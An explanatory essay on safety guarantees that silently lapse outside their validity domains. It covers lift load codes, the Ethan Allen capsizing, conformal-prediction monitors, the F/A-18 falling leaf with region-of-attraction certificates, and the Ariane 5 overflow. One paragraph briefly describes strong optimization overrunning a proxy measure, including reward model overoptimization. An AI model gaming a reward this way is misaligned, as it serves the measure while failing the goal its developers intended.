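# When the assumptions behind a safety guarantee stop holding

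## What a safety guarantee assumes

A safety guarantee is a checkable claim about how a system will behave, derived from a proof, an analysis or a test. Aircraft, medical devices, software and AI systems all contain safety components, which are parts that others rely on to prevent, detect or stop harm. People trust these components because of such guarantees, but each guarantee holds only under certain conditions.

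The safety guarantee for a passenger lift assumes a limit on its load. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Rated Load of Passenger Elevators* requires a lift to safely lower, stop and hold a car carrying up to 25% more than its rated load, though it need not run normally while doing so. A lift rated at 1,000 kg must therefore meet this requirement with up to 1,250 kg. If someone wheels in 1,500 kg of floor tiles, the guarantee is still true but doesn't cover that load, so the lift may or may not hold.

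The number on the plate also depends on assumptions that are not printed there. *Comparison of Worldwide Lift Safety Standards* (ISO, 2004) found that the lift codes of Europe, North America, Japan and Australia all rest on unproved assumptions, and that none sets them out clearly. European code writers assumed that the average passenger weighs 75 kg, while Canadian ones assumed 72.5 kg. They made no allowance for overloading in freight lifts because they assumed that attendants would obey the notice in the car. Some of the shared assumptions turned out to be false. The codes once ignored the possibility that a car could run away upwards, but by 2004 the European, North American and Australian codes recognized it.

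An assumption is a condition that must be true of the real system for the guarantee to apply to it. A guarantee's validity domain is the set of conditions under which all its assumptions hold. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) defines a similar term, "domain of validation", as the region of inputs for which a model's responses compare well with the reference its makers test it against. The standard separately defines a model's "limits" as the widest bounds within which it still produces results. These limits can lie well beyond the domain of validation, and the results the model produces between the two look like any others.

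That gap allows a silent lapse, in which a guarantee stops applying but nothing about the component shows it. The tour boat Ethan Allen is a non-digital example. The US Coast Guard certified it in the 1960s for 48 passengers and two crew. On October 2, 2005, it capsized on Lake George, New York, while carrying 47 passengers and one crew member, which was within its limit. Twenty passengers died. The US National Transportation Safety Board, NTSB (2006), later calculated that the boat should have carried only 14 passengers. According to *M/V Ethan Allen*, Henry's presentation of the board's stability study, the limit of 48 was right for the boat's open hull in 1964 and passengers averaging 140 pounds. The boat later got a canvas canopy, then a wooden one in 1989, but nobody reassessed its stability. The passengers that day averaged almost 178 pounds. About three quarters of the excess weight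 came from the outdated passenger limit and one quarter from heavier passengers. The boat was in good condition and had no known earlier incidents.

Components that learn from data are especially prone to lapses of this kind. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) pointed out that such components depend strongly on the properties of their inputs and tend to fail silently when the inputs are not what they should be. The usual name for this problem is distribution shift, meaning a difference between the data that developers used to build or calibrate a component and the data it now receives. Of 36 public incidents with AI systems in the dataset of *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), 19 were silent, and the median time to detection across all 36 was 72 hours. Neither figure applies to AI systems in general, because the sample consists of incidents with documented harm and so excludes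 silent failures that nobody has noticed yet.

### From the model to the real system

In November 2025 Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, wrote down how a proof reaches the world. Their subject is cyber-physical systems, in which computers sense and steer physical machinery, as in autonomous cars and many medical devices. Anyone who proves such a system safe proves it of a model, a simplified description in mathematics or code. The passenger wants a guarantee about the car. An assumption has to join the two:

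(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

Here m is the model, and x is the material the designers had before deployment, such as training data or calibration logs. Ĝ is the abstract guarantee, a property that a theorem or a computation can establish for m and x alone. On the right, w is the real system, e is the conditions it operates in, such as weather and network delays, and G is the operational guarantee, a claim about that system in those conditions. The letter u stands for the combination (w, e, m, x), and A is the assumption, a statement about u that may be true or false. The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies", ∧ means "and", and ⇒ means "implies". In words, if the model and its data satisfy the abstract guarantee and the assumption holds, then the real system satisfies the operational guarantee in its operating conditions.

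Li and colleagues give the example of "no distribution shift" for a monitor for machines. In *Neural Predictive Monitoring under Partial Observability*, Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti (2021) trained a neural network to predict from noisy sensor readings whether a system will reach an unsafe state within a set time. They used a technique called conformal prediction to give each prediction a prediction region, a set of possible answers that should contain the true one with probability 1 − ε, where the designer picks ε. If ε is 0.05, the region should contain the true answer 95 times in 100. The designers set aside calibration examples whose true answers they know and measure how badly the network's output fits each of them. For a new reading, they exclude a possible answer only if it fits worse than a fraction 1 − ε of the calibration examples did.

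In the formula, m is the trained network, x the data used to train and calibrate it, and Ĝ the coverage of 1 − ε. A is the statement that the readings w produces in e follow the same distribution as x. If they do, the coverage also holds on the real machine. If a sensor ages, or the machine moves to a colder plant, the calibration examples may no longer represent the readings the network receives. The 95% coverage is then no longer guaranteed, although the network still produces prediction regions as before.

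A implies G, but not the reverse, so when A is false we lose the reason to believe G, though G may still be true. Cairoli and colleagues found an example. Conformal prediction requires exchangeable data, meaning that reordering a sample leaves its joint probability unchanged. Successive readings from one running machine violate that requirement because each depends on the ones before. Even so, on their benchmark models the regions covered the true answer at close to the nominal rate. This is reassuring about those benchmarks but gives little support elsewhere, since correlated readings from a familiar system are a milder violation than readings from a system that has changed. It does suggest that Li and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they define an assumption as a necessary condition.

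The formula also shows why a designer cannot settle whether A holds by proving more. The designer can inspect the model and the data in advance, but A is partly about w and e, and the full range of e can be inspected only once the system is running.

### What published guarantees leave unstated

Li and colleagues examined 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 to find out which assumptions researchers state: 43 on verification, 36 on control and 25 on runtime assurance, the study of checks and recoveries during operation. They extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees, and tagged each assumption by what it concerned. An assumption could have several tags, so the shares below are out of 637 tags.

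Modeling assumptions, such as that a set of equations captures a vehicle's motion well enough, made up 53.8% of the assumptions. External constraints such as the behavior of other agents made up 19.0%, physical conditions 18.7%, and sensing and perception 8.5%. Safety was the most common kind of guarantee, yet perception had a smaller share among the assumptions behind safety than among those behind feasibility or performance. This is odd, because missing an obstacle is one of the most obvious ways for a vehicle to become unsafe. Authors rarely stated assumptions about neural networks, and mostly treated a network like any other mathematical function. Many safety guarantees also held only from a declared set of starting states, and a later user could easily mistake such a guarantee for a general one. As an example of better practice, Li and colleagues cite Yang and Ozay, whose safety proof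 requires that no more than a fixed number of measurements go missing in any window of a given length, which a program can count.

These findings come only from published papers. A manufacturer may keep a thorough, unpublished list of sensor limits, and Li and colleagues concede that the gaps may not exist in deployed systems; page limits and academic habit could also produce them. Their selection of papers with explicit guarantees probably favored modeling and verification over case studies of deployment. They left out security, real-time scheduling and human interaction, and their broad tag for "system abstraction" may have included some assumptions that were really about sensors or networks. They also did not measure how often any assumption fails in use. The survey is good evidence for the narrower claim that an engineer who takes a guarantee from this literature will usually learn more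 about the model it requires than about the sensors.

### Three ways out of a validity domain

Some assumptions are wrong from the start, and others become wrong over time. *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (Leveson, 2015) bases a program for monitoring assumptions on this distinction. The lift codes' assumption about upward runaway was wrong from the beginning, while the Ethan Allen's limit was sound when the Coast Guard set it but later became wrong. A guarantee that is sound at first can stop applying in three ways.

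The system's own state can leave the domain where the guarantee holds. Control engineers often use linearization, which replaces a curved relationship with its straight-line approximation at one operating point. A violent maneuver can carry an aircraft so far from that point that the analysis no longer applies, even though neither the aircraft nor the air has changed. The aircraft can leave the domain and return within seconds.

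An assumption can also fail because the system's surroundings or use change. Passengers get heavier, or operators start to switch off safety devices because work goes faster without them. In one of Leveson's examples, airspace becomes more crowded than the designers of an air traffic system considered. Alterations to the system itself, like the boat's canopies, have the same effect because the old analysis no longer describes the system. These changes tend to be gradual and rarely reverse by themselves. Where a component runs on data, they may appear as distribution shift, which statistical tests can sometimes detect by comparing new data with old.

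Optimization can also push a system outside the conditions its guarantee assumes. Searching for whatever scores highest on a measure favors cases that the measure overrates, and a harder search reaches more unusual cases. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of agents that are part of the world they act in, describes how strong optimization leaves the range where the measure matches the goal, often with little or no warning. Weak optimization may reveal no problem, so a trial that uses it is poor evidence of what strong optimization will do. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) applies the same idea to reward models, which are trained to score outputs in place of human judges when developers train another model.

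### Checks before, during and after use

Proofs, tests and certification all take place before a system is used. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that verification relies on models and assumptions fixed at design time, even though nobody can fully anticipate the environment of a system that learns. Designers can still prepare responses to changes they foresee, such as new construction on a site, and Leveson calls changes with a planned response signposts. Adding a roof to a tour boat would have been a good signpost, but according to the NTSB there was no clear requirement to reassess a vessel after modifying it.

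During use, a runtime monitor watches the running system and checks stated conditions. When it raises an alarm, a fallback, meaning a simpler action or controller, can take over. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which deals with AI that acts through physical machines, recommends that engineers specify for each monitored condition the assumption at stake, the signal and its update rate, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who has the authority to resolve the event. Monitors can fail because of stale information, wrong thresholds or too many alerts. They can also work exactly as configured and still miss a hazard. Leveson recounts that at the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, the site of the 1984 gas release, the refrigeration unit for the toxic chemical was turned off, most likely to save money, and the threshold of the high-temperature alarm was raised to match,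 which removed the chance of an early warning. A monitor may also need guarantees of its own. The error rate of the runtime monitor that Cairoli and colleagues built depends on an assumption about data that something else would have to check.

The remaining option is to check the assumptions afterwards, in an audit or an accident investigation. After the loss of the Ethan Allen, investigators gave a sister boat, the de Champlain, the Coast Guard's simplified stability test for 48 passengers, and Henry reports that it failed. Its wooden canopy dated from 1990, so anyone could have run the same test in the 15 years before the accident.

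To analyze a lapse, it helps to ask what exactly the guarantee covered, where its limits were written down, what checked them, and how the lapse was discovered. In *NASA Standard for Models and Simulations*, Blattnig, Luckring and colleagues answer these questions for Crater, a program that NASA's contractor used in 2003 to estimate whether a piece of foam had damaged the heat-protection tiles of the space shuttle Columbia. The guarantee was that, within its validated range, Crater predicted more damage than actually occurred. The limits were recorded in its test database. The foam was 400 times larger than the validated inputs, but no check stopped the analysis. Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile, and the engineers discounted the result, partly because the program had overstated damage in tests with small projectiles. Managers never received a full account of the assumptions, which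 the accident investigation board set out after the shuttle was lost.

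## F/A-18 flight control and the limits of linear models

The F/A-18 Hornet is a US Navy fighter that first flew in 1978. Computers move its ailerons, rudders and tailplane in response to the pilot's stick and the sensors. The rules that determine how far each surface moves are called the flight control law. Engineers tested the original control law with linear models and simulations, and it passed. Hornets then began to crash in an oscillation known as the falling leaf, which no linear model can reproduce.

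### Local and global stability

Pilots trim an aircraft for steady flight by setting the controls so that the forces on it balance. Trim is an equilibrium, and it is stable if the aircraft returns to it after a small disturbance. To check this, engineers describe the aircraft by state variables, such as its angles and rotation rates, and write an equation for how fast each one changes. These equations are nonlinear and hard to solve, so engineers usually linearize them, replacing each with its tangent at the trim point.

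In a linear system, doubling a disturbance doubles the response, so if small disturbances die out, large ones do too, and stability is global. Nonlinear systems don't scale this way. They may return to equilibrium after a small disturbance but diverge after a larger one, in which case stability is only local. The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the system returns to its equilibrium.

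An equation with one variable shows the difference:

x′ = −x + x³

Here x′ is the rate at which x changes. At x = 0 both terms are zero, so zero is an equilibrium. Near zero the cube is tiny (0.001 when x is 0.1), and linearization drops it. That leaves x′ = −x, whose solutions shrink to zero from any starting value.

To see what the full equation does, take V = x², the squared distance from the equilibrium. Its rate of change is

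V′ = 2x · x′ = −2x²(1 − x²)

This is negative whenever |x| is between 0 and 1, so x moves back toward zero. When |x| is greater than 1, it is positive and x moves away from zero. Starting from 0.9, x falls to 0.60 after one unit of time and 0.10 after three. The linear model predicts 0.33 and 0.04, which is too fast, but it is right that x approaches zero. Starting from 1.1, x reaches 1.38 after half a unit of time and grows without limit before time 0.88. The linear model predicts that x will have fallen to 0.46 by then.

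V is an example of a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else, and falling along every path in some region around the equilibrium. Suppose the set where V is at most some number γ is bounded, and V falls everywhere in it. A path that starts in this set can't leave, because V would have to rise, and it must converge to the equilibrium. We can therefore show that the whole set belongs to the region of attraction without solving the equation.

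A more careful linearization would not help, because the slope of the dynamics at the trim point does not determine how the aircraft behaves further away. Chakraborty, Seiler and Balas (2010) demonstrated this in *Nonlinear Region of Attraction Analysis for Flight Control Verification and Validation*, using a model of a NASA research aircraft, a remote-controlled airliner at 5.5% scale. They added an invented cubic term that weakened the damping of fast pitching motions. The region of attraction shrank considerably, but the linearization did not change, because the new term has zero slope at the trim point.

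### The falling leaf

In a falling leaf, the aircraft rolls and yaws from side to side in step, rolling at up to about 120° per second and yawing at up to about 50° per second. The angle of attack, between the wing and the oncoming air, can reach 70°, and the sideslip, the sideways angle of the airflow, swings 40° each way. At such angles, sideslip rolls the aircraft violently and the tail fins no longer keep it pointing into the oncoming air. The combined roll and yaw also push the nose up more strongly than the tailplane can push it down.

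In this kind of loss of control, an F/A-18 Hornet typically falls 12,000 feet and sometimes 24,000, according to Mitchell's 2004 thesis, *F/A-18A-D Flight Control Computer … Developmental Flight Testing*. Mitchell, a Navy test pilot, had lost about 14,000 feet in a similar incident in 1998. In most aircraft, wind noise, shaking and sluggish controls warn the pilot near the limit, but Mitchell found these cues much subtler in the Hornet. As late as 2003, the flight manual set no angle-of-attack limit for a Hornet armed only with air-to-air missiles if its center of gravity was within range, except for two-seaters above Mach 0.7.

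Sources differ on how many aircraft crashed. Mitchell counts 20 Hornets lost to out-of-control flight by 2004 and attributes 18 of them to the falling leaf. MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides also give 20 for all out-of-control flight. FlightGlobal reported a military test team's estimate of at least eight for the falling leaf and other such events combined. This is probably an earlier count, since eight of Mitchell's 18 crashes came in 1999 or later. Potter (2001), in *Analysis of programs and procedures designed to mitigate F/A-18 mishaps*, ranked loss of control third among the causes of Hornet losses, after flying into the ground and midair collisions.

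The recovery procedure also rested on an untested assumption. For nearly twenty years, the manual told pilots to push the stick fully forward, based only on simulation. Nobody tried this in flight during the aircraft's development, and when the Navy tested it in 1999, it made the motion worse. Pilots then learned to release the controls, which the testers had found "very dependable", but Mitchell counts seven more falling-leaf crashes from 2000 on.

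The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, had recommended a better remedy in 1990, which was to make the control law also respond to sideslip and to the rate at which sideslip changes. Pilots worried that this would make the aircraft less agile, and in 1993 the Navy withheld support and instead funded the aircraft's successor, the Super Hornet. Accounts of the revised law usually date it to 2001. The Super Hornet had it first, and by Mitchell's account the version for older Hornets was flight-tested from May 2002 to April 2003. Test pilots flew 48 spins and 63 tailslides, in which the aircraft runs out of speed while pointing upwards. The new law suppressed the falling leaf throughout. The tests cost almost $4 million, about a tenth of the price of one Hornet, and the Navy expected to lose ten more Hornets without a change.

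The tests also exposed a fault in the spin protection, a runtime monitor with a fallback. When the computers detected a spin, they displayed an arrow, and if the stick moved more than 0.3 inches toward it, they switched to a simpler recovery mode. A falling leaf is not a spin, but it yaws fast enough to trigger the arrow. A software change in 1984 had made these false arrows rarer without eliminating them. In the two-seat test aircraft, sideways forces alone moved the stick by more than an inch, so the fallback engaged without the pilot commanding it. This switched off the new sideslip feedback during the motion it was meant to stop. Engineers raised the threshold to 0.75 inches, which prevented the problem except under the highest forces.

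### Linear tests of the two control laws

In the two-part paper *Susceptibility of F/A-18 Flight Control Laws to the Falling Leaf Mode*, Chakraborty, Seiler and Balas investigated why the original law had passed its tests. In the first part, they linearized a model of the aircraft at eight trim points, all at 350 feet per second and 25,000 feet, with bank angles up to 35° and sideslip of either 0° or 10°. They then ran the same tests on both laws.

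Certification relies heavily on two measures of how much can change before the aircraft becomes unstable. The gain margin is the factor by which the strength of a feedback signal can change, and the phase margin is how far the response can lag, in degrees of a cycle. A typical requirement is 6 decibels (a factor of about two) and 45°. At the trim point with the worst results, the rudder channel had margins of 21.8 decibels and 69.5° under the original law and 21.7 decibels and 70.8° under the revised law. These margins are too similar to show which law left the aircraft prone to the falling leaf.

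More advanced linear tools did favor the revised law, but only for some kinds of modeling error. One of them, μ analysis, measures a stability margin, which is the size of the smallest modeling error that would make the aircraft unstable. When the errors in each control channel stayed separate, the two laws had similar margins, with the original's slightly larger in turns without sideslip (0.97 to 0.87). When errors in one channel could affect another, the revised law had the larger margin, both without sideslip (0.82 to 0.54) and with it (0.49 to 0.33). It makes sense to test for such errors because the aircraft's roll and yaw affect each other. But Chakraborty and colleagues already knew which law had failed, while engineers in the 1970s would have had to decide in advance which of these results to trust.

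A nonlinear simulation with nine state variables does reproduce the falling leaf, for example from a start with 20° of sideslip and a 40° angle of attack. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that the original validation lacked the right analysis tools, and that its aerodynamic data were not at fault. Their evidence does not fully support this, because they built their simulation from flight data on a research version of the F/A-18, published mostly in the 1990s, which the original engineers did not have. Their work does show that random simulations can miss the problem even with a good model. The simulations reveal it only if one of them starts from the right conditions, so many runs can return to trim without ruling it out.

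### Bounding the region of attraction

In the second part of the paper, Chakraborty and colleagues estimated how far a disturbance can push each version of the aircraft before it fails to return. They used seven state variables, six for the aircraft and one for the controller, and measured the size of a disturbance by a single number:

b = (sideslip / 10°)² + (angle of attack / 25°)² + (roll rate / 35° per second)² + …

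The other four terms cover pitch rate, yaw rate, bank angle and the controller's variable. Each is a deviation from trim, divided by roughly the largest deviation expected in flight. A gust that adds 10° of sideslip gives b = 1. If it also raises the angle of attack by 25°, b is 2, and if it sets the aircraft rolling 35° per second faster as well, b is 3. The states up to a given b form an ellipsoid around the trim point. The aim is to find the largest b for which the aircraft returns to trim from every state in the ellipsoid.

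Simulation gives a bound from outside. The program picks a random state on the surface of a large ellipsoid and simulates what follows. If the aircraft diverges, the largest safe ellipsoid must be smaller than this one, so the program records the result, reduces b by 0.5% and tries again. Chakraborty and colleagues ran two million simulations for each law. The smallest b at which they found a divergent start was 2.298 for the original law and 5.895 for the revised one. (They also print 5.836 once, but the start that they list works out at 5.895.)

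A bound from inside needs a proof, for which they used Lyapunov functions. The difficulty is to show that V falls at every point of a seven-dimensional set. Andy, Topcu and colleagues (2010), in *Ask the Experts*, explain the method, called sum-of-squares optimization. A polynomial that equals a sum of squares can't be negative anywhere, and a computer can search for such a sum by solving a standard problem about matrices. The answer may be far from obvious. For instance,

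x² + 2x⁴ + 2x³y − x²y² + 5y⁴ = x² + ½(2x² − 3y² + xy)² + ½(y² + 3xy)²

To prove that V falls wherever V ≤ γ, the computer looks for a multiplier s, itself a sum of squares, that makes the expression

−V′ + s(V − γ)

a sum of squares too. Inside the set, V − γ is zero or negative, so the whole expression can be non-negative only if V′ is zero or negative. A tiny extra term rules out zero. In the one-variable example, the choice s = 2x² reduces the expression to 2(1 − γ)x², which is a square times a positive number for every γ below 1. This identity is a certificate: anyone can multiply it out and confirm that all starts with |x| below 1 return.

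The remaining problem is to find a good V. The linearized equations provide a first one, a quadratic function that always works close enough to trim. Chakraborty and colleagues improved on it by repeating three steps:

1. Keep V fixed, and find the largest γ for which V provably falls.
2. Find the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the set where V ≤ γ.
3. Keep the multipliers fixed, and look for a new V that still meets every condition, which usually leaves room for γ and b to grow in the next round.

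They stopped when b no longer increased. The table gives the largest b that each method established.

| Method | Original law | Revised law |
|---|---|---|
| From inside, V from the linearization | 0.0051 | 0.0082 |
| From inside, improved V of degree 2 | 0.8921 | 3.719 |
| From inside, improved V of degree 4 | 2.006 | 4.299 |
| From outside, two million simulations | 2.298 | 5.895 |

The values from the linearization are correct but too small to be useful. A b of 0.0051 covers a sideslip of 0.7° or a change of 1.8° in angle of attack, limits that light turbulence could exceed. The improved functions of degree 4 cover 14° of sideslip under the original law and 21° under the revised one. For the original law, the inner and outer bounds nearly meet, so a better V could extend the guarantee only slightly.

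The two ranges, 2.006 to 2.298 and 4.299 to 5.895, don't overlap, so in this model the revised law has the larger safe ellipsoid wherever the exact values lie. With the b = 3 gust, the revised law is certain to bring the aircraft back, while under the original law some disturbances of that size end in loss of control. Chakraborty and colleagues also report that the certified volume is about 14 times as large under the revised law. The certified region extends only 46% further in any one direction, but that increase compounds across seven dimensions.

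### What the certificate assumes

The certificate applies to a set of polynomials that approximates the aircraft at one flight condition, a steady turn with 35° of bank. In Li and colleagues' formula, the certificate is an abstract guarantee.

Sum-of-squares methods work only on polynomials, so Chakraborty and colleagues fitted cubic polynomials to the nonlinear equations. To check the fit, they compared the polynomials with the original equations at 30,000 random points for each control law. The error was under 10% at 88% of the points for the original law and at about 90% for the revised one. They give no upper limit for the error at the remaining points and note that there was no rigorous way to compute one. The proof is meant to cover every point in the region, so if the real V′ is positive in even a small area where the fit is poor, the aircraft could leave the region there. They also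 simulated both models from many starting points and found that the paths mostly agreed. This makes a large error unlikely, but sampling cannot rule one out in advance, which is one reason to compare a system with its model while it runs, as the method ModelPlex does.

The certified region also extends beyond the data. For the revised law, it includes angles of attack from −32° to 72°, but the cubic fit used angles from about −5° to 45°, and the underlying aerodynamic model is valid from 0° to 60°. There were no flight data for sideslip, so Chakraborty and colleagues assumed that the sideways force and the rolling and yawing moments grow in proportion to it. The nonlinear analysis therefore relies on a linear approximation for sideslip, even though sideslip drives the falling leaf.

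The model also assumes that airspeed is constant, the pilot's stick stays centered, and the control surfaces move instantly and without limit. On a real Hornet the tailplane can turn no faster than 40° per second and no farther than 24° one way and 10.5° the other. An aircraft in violent motion may well reach those limits, and as Mitchell's tests showed, its stick may not stay centered. The falling leaf, with 40° of sideslip, lies well outside both certified regions. The analysis therefore supports the claim that the revised law makes the motion harder to enter, but the evidence that it stops the motion comes from the flight tests.

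Some of these simplifications were unavoidable, because the computation grows quickly with the number of state variables. In 2010, Andy and colleagues put the practical limit at eight to ten state variables for systems with cubic equations, and warned that the numerical reliability of the solvers needed more research. With seven variables and a V of degree 4, the matrix in the search has up to 120 rows, and the calculation for the original law took almost eight hours. Restoring the three aircraft variables that Chakraborty and colleagues left out, and adding one for each type of control surface, would bring the problem to 13 variables and the matrix to as many as 560 rows.

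One way to avoid polynomial equations is to estimate the region from recorded or simulated flights. In *Nonlinear Trajectory-Based Region of Attraction Estimation for Aircraft Dynamics Analysis*, Lai, Cunis and Burlion (2021) did this for the NASA scale airliner, using four state variables and 8,565 simulated flights. They calculated a value of V for each start that returned to trim and fitted a polynomial to those values. The method needs no equations for the aircraft, but it does not give a proof. The estimated region included 261 of the 7,225 starts known to diverge. The solver also found no function that met all the conditions. Some starts at extreme angles of attack returned to trim, but Lai and colleagues suspect that this was an artifact, because a stalled aircraft tends to roll and their model did not include roll.

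## Ariane 5: guidance software reused outside its range

The Hornet's control law failed when violent motion carried the aircraft beyond the conditions its engineers had analyzed. The guidance software of Ariane 5, a European satellite launcher, failed in normal flight because engineers had reused it from an older rocket that flew a different path. Ariane 5 first flew on June 4, 1996, from Kourou in French Guiana, carrying four satellites. About 37 seconds after its main engine ignited, it swerved, broke up and exploded. *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Le Lann, 1996) puts the loss at about $370 million and a year's delay. The European Space Agency (ESA) and the French space agency, CNES, appointed a board of inquiry chaired by Lions, which presented its findings six weeks after the accident in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996).

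### Why the alignment function ran in flight

Ariane 5's main computer needed the rocket's orientation and velocity to steer it. An inertial reference system supplied both. It measured rotation with laser gyroscopes and acceleration with accelerometers, and its own computer turned the readings into angles and velocities. The rocket carried two of these systems, with identical hardware and software. One was active, and the other ran alongside it as a backup that the main computer would switch to if the active one failed.

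Before launch, each unit finds the vertical from gravity and north from the Earth's rotation. This alignment normally takes 45 minutes or more, and it assumes the rocket is standing still at a known position. After lift-off, the alignment function treats the rocket's real movements as sensor errors, so its results are meaningless.

The alignment function kept running after lift-off because earlier Ariane rockets had required it. On Ariane 4, the units entered flight mode nine seconds before ignition, and four seconds later the rocket began steps that took hours to reset. If controllers halted the countdown between those two points, they could restart it quickly only if the alignment was still intact. Engineers therefore let the function run for 50 seconds after the start of flight mode, long enough for the ground equipment to regain full control. Controllers used this feature once, in 1989.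 Ariane 5 had a different countdown and didn't need the feature, but the project kept it so that both rockets could share the same software. On Ariane 5, flight mode began three seconds before ignition and lift-off came about seven seconds after ignition, so the function ran for the first 40 seconds of flight.

### The overflow

The alignment function calculated the horizontal bias, which indicated how precise the alignment was. This value depended on the horizontal velocity sensed by the unit, which should be close to zero on the launch pad. Horizontal velocity grows in flight, and it built up five times faster on Ariane 5 than on Ariane 4.

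The software calculated the horizontal bias as a 64-bit floating-point number, a format with room for enormous values, and then converted it to a 16-bit signed integer. Sixteen bits have 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible combinations. Half of them represent negative numbers, so the range is

−2¹⁵ = −32,768 to 2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767

Programmers usually multiply a quantity by a scale factor to make full use of the integer, so these limits are not speeds. Garlington (1997), in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*, gives an example with invented numbers. Suppose a bias of 25 is scaled to 32,767, the largest value a 16-bit signed integer can hold. If Ariane 4 never produces a bias above 20, the scaled value never exceeds 26,214, which fits. A bias of 26 would become about 34,078, which is too large.

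The failure began 36.7 seconds after ignition, about 30 seconds after lift-off:

1. In the backup unit, the horizontal bias exceeded the limit and the conversion caused an operand error. The software had no specific response to this error, so the unit followed the general rule for errors: it reported a failure, saved the details in permanent memory and shut down its processor.
2. About 0.05 seconds later, the active unit did the same.
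3. The main computer could not switch to the backup, which had already stopped. The active unit was now sending diagnostic data, which the main computer read as flight data.
4. Read that way, the data indicated a large deviation that had not occurred. To correct it, the main computer swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.
5. The rocket turned more than 20° away from the oncoming air. Aerodynamic forces tore the boosters from the main stage, and this triggered the self-destruct system.

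The overflow happened because Ariane 5's planned trajectory lay outside the software's range, not because the rocket flew too fast. According to de Dalmau and Gigou, in *Ariane-5*, an article from ESA's launcher department, the rocket was within its specification and slightly slower than planned after 30 seconds of flight, at Mach 0.53 instead of 0.56. Ten seconds later, the alignment function would have switched itself off.

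Telemetry quickly pointed investigators to the inertial units. They recovered the two units from the swamp and savanna near the launch pad and read the details of the error from the units' memory.

### Why the conversion was unprotected

Engineers had foreseen this type of error. While designing the software, they analyzed every operation that could cause an exception, an error that interrupts a program. They found seven variables at risk of an operand error and protected four. *Bogues de logiciel et bogues de management* (palm123, 2020), an article on a French community site, reproduces what it presents as a scan of the code. In that scan, the software replaces any vertical bias outside the range −32,768 to 32,767 with the nearest limit, but it converts the horizontal bias without a check.

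Such checks take computing time, and the project had set a maximum workload of 80% for the unit's computer. The partners left three variables unprotected, including the horizontal bias, because they judged that each was either physically limited or had a large safety margin. The French computer scientist Berry (1996) points out in the talk *Logiciels* that removing the useless function would have saved more time than omitting a check. But the function could be removed only on Ariane 5, because Ariane 4 still needed it.

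Jézéquel and Meyer (1997) write in *Design by Contract* that the analysis was right for Ariane 4 but did not hold for Ariane 5. The board confirmed the conclusion for Ariane 4, finding that on that rocket's trajectory the horizontal bias stays below the limit, with an adequate margin, for the first 40 seconds. But the board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to analyze the unprotected variables, and it concluded that nobody had fully understood what values the horizontal bias could take after lift-off. The guarantee may therefore have rested on a weaker argument than Jézéquel and Meyer suggest. If engineers had written down that the guarantee depended on Ariane 4's trajectory, their successors would have known what to recheck.

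Nothing in the source code explained why the variable was left unprotected. Lions writes that the volume of documents unintentionally hid the assumption from outside reviewers. Jézéquel and Meyer say that an obscure part of a mission document stated the 16-bit requirement, but Garlington considers the board's wording too ambiguous to establish this. The unit's specification did not list the operating limits that followed from its design. The board thought such a list should be mandatory for every mission-critical device, and that here it would have revealed the conflict with Ariane 5's trajectory.

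Nothing in the process required a new analysis for Ariane 5. The partners had agreed to leave the new rocket's trajectory out of the inertial reference unit's requirements. The project also managed each unit as a single piece of hardware, so reviewers did not examine the software inside it in the same detail, as de Dalmau and Gigou acknowledge. The supplier knew the code, but another company was responsible for the rocket as a whole.

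### Two units with the same error

Nothing in flight depended on the alignment results, so the overflow did not have to destroy the rocket. It did because the specification required the processor to stop after any exception. The board traced this rule to the Ariane program's culture of preparing only for random hardware failures. When hardware breaks, it makes sense to shut down the faulty unit and switch to a working one. Berry describes a space industry rule that a failure is not serious as long as the system detects it. That works for mechanical parts, which wear out, but a software error is there from the start.

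In Welcome to the Jungle's *The Ariane 5 Failure*, an investigator who analyzed the code recalls that the operand error did no harm by itself, and that the damage came from later code that treated it as a sign of broken hardware. In a 1997 Usenet post, Eachus claims engineers had proved that on Ariane 4 this error could only mean a hardware fault. His post is weak evidence, and it fits poorly with the board's finding about trajectory data. But if he is right, the shutdown rule and the omission of the check both depended on Ariane 4's trajectory, so the move to Ariane 5 undermined both.

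A simple calculation shows how much the backup depended on failures being random. Suppose each unit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking down during a launch. If the breakdowns are independent, the chance of losing both is

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

or one in a million. With a shared software error, the two units sense the same motion and perform the same calculation, so whenever one fails, the other does too. The chance of losing both is then the same as the chance of losing one. On Ariane 5's planned trajectory that was close to certain, and Berry remarks that a hundred rockets would all have exploded at the same point.

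More copies of the same unit would not have helped. Le Lann argues that engineers must either prove that a system has no shared faults or build its backups to different designs. But Berry notes that writing the software twice doubles development costs, and that engineers must decide what to do when the versions disagree. He had seen cases where they simply chose the one on the left. Two teams working from the same specification, which did not include Ariane 5's trajectory, might also both have chosen 16 bits.

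Le Lann identifies a further unstated assumption, that a failed unit would stop sending data, but the active unit sent diagnostic data over the same connection as its measurements. A main computer that could distinguish the two would not have saved this flight, because neither unit was still supplying measurements. It would have helped more if the units had kept sending their best estimates after the error, as the board suggested.

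### Tests that would have exposed the fault

The supplier had tested the unit under harsher environmental conditions than Ariane 5 would impose, but nobody had tested it with the new rocket's countdown and trajectory. Engineers could have done so on the ground by placing the unit on a turntable to imitate the rocket's rotation and feeding it simulated accelerometer signals. According to Lions, this test would have exposed the fault. The main reason nobody ran it was that the specification, which set out what to test, did not include the trajectory.

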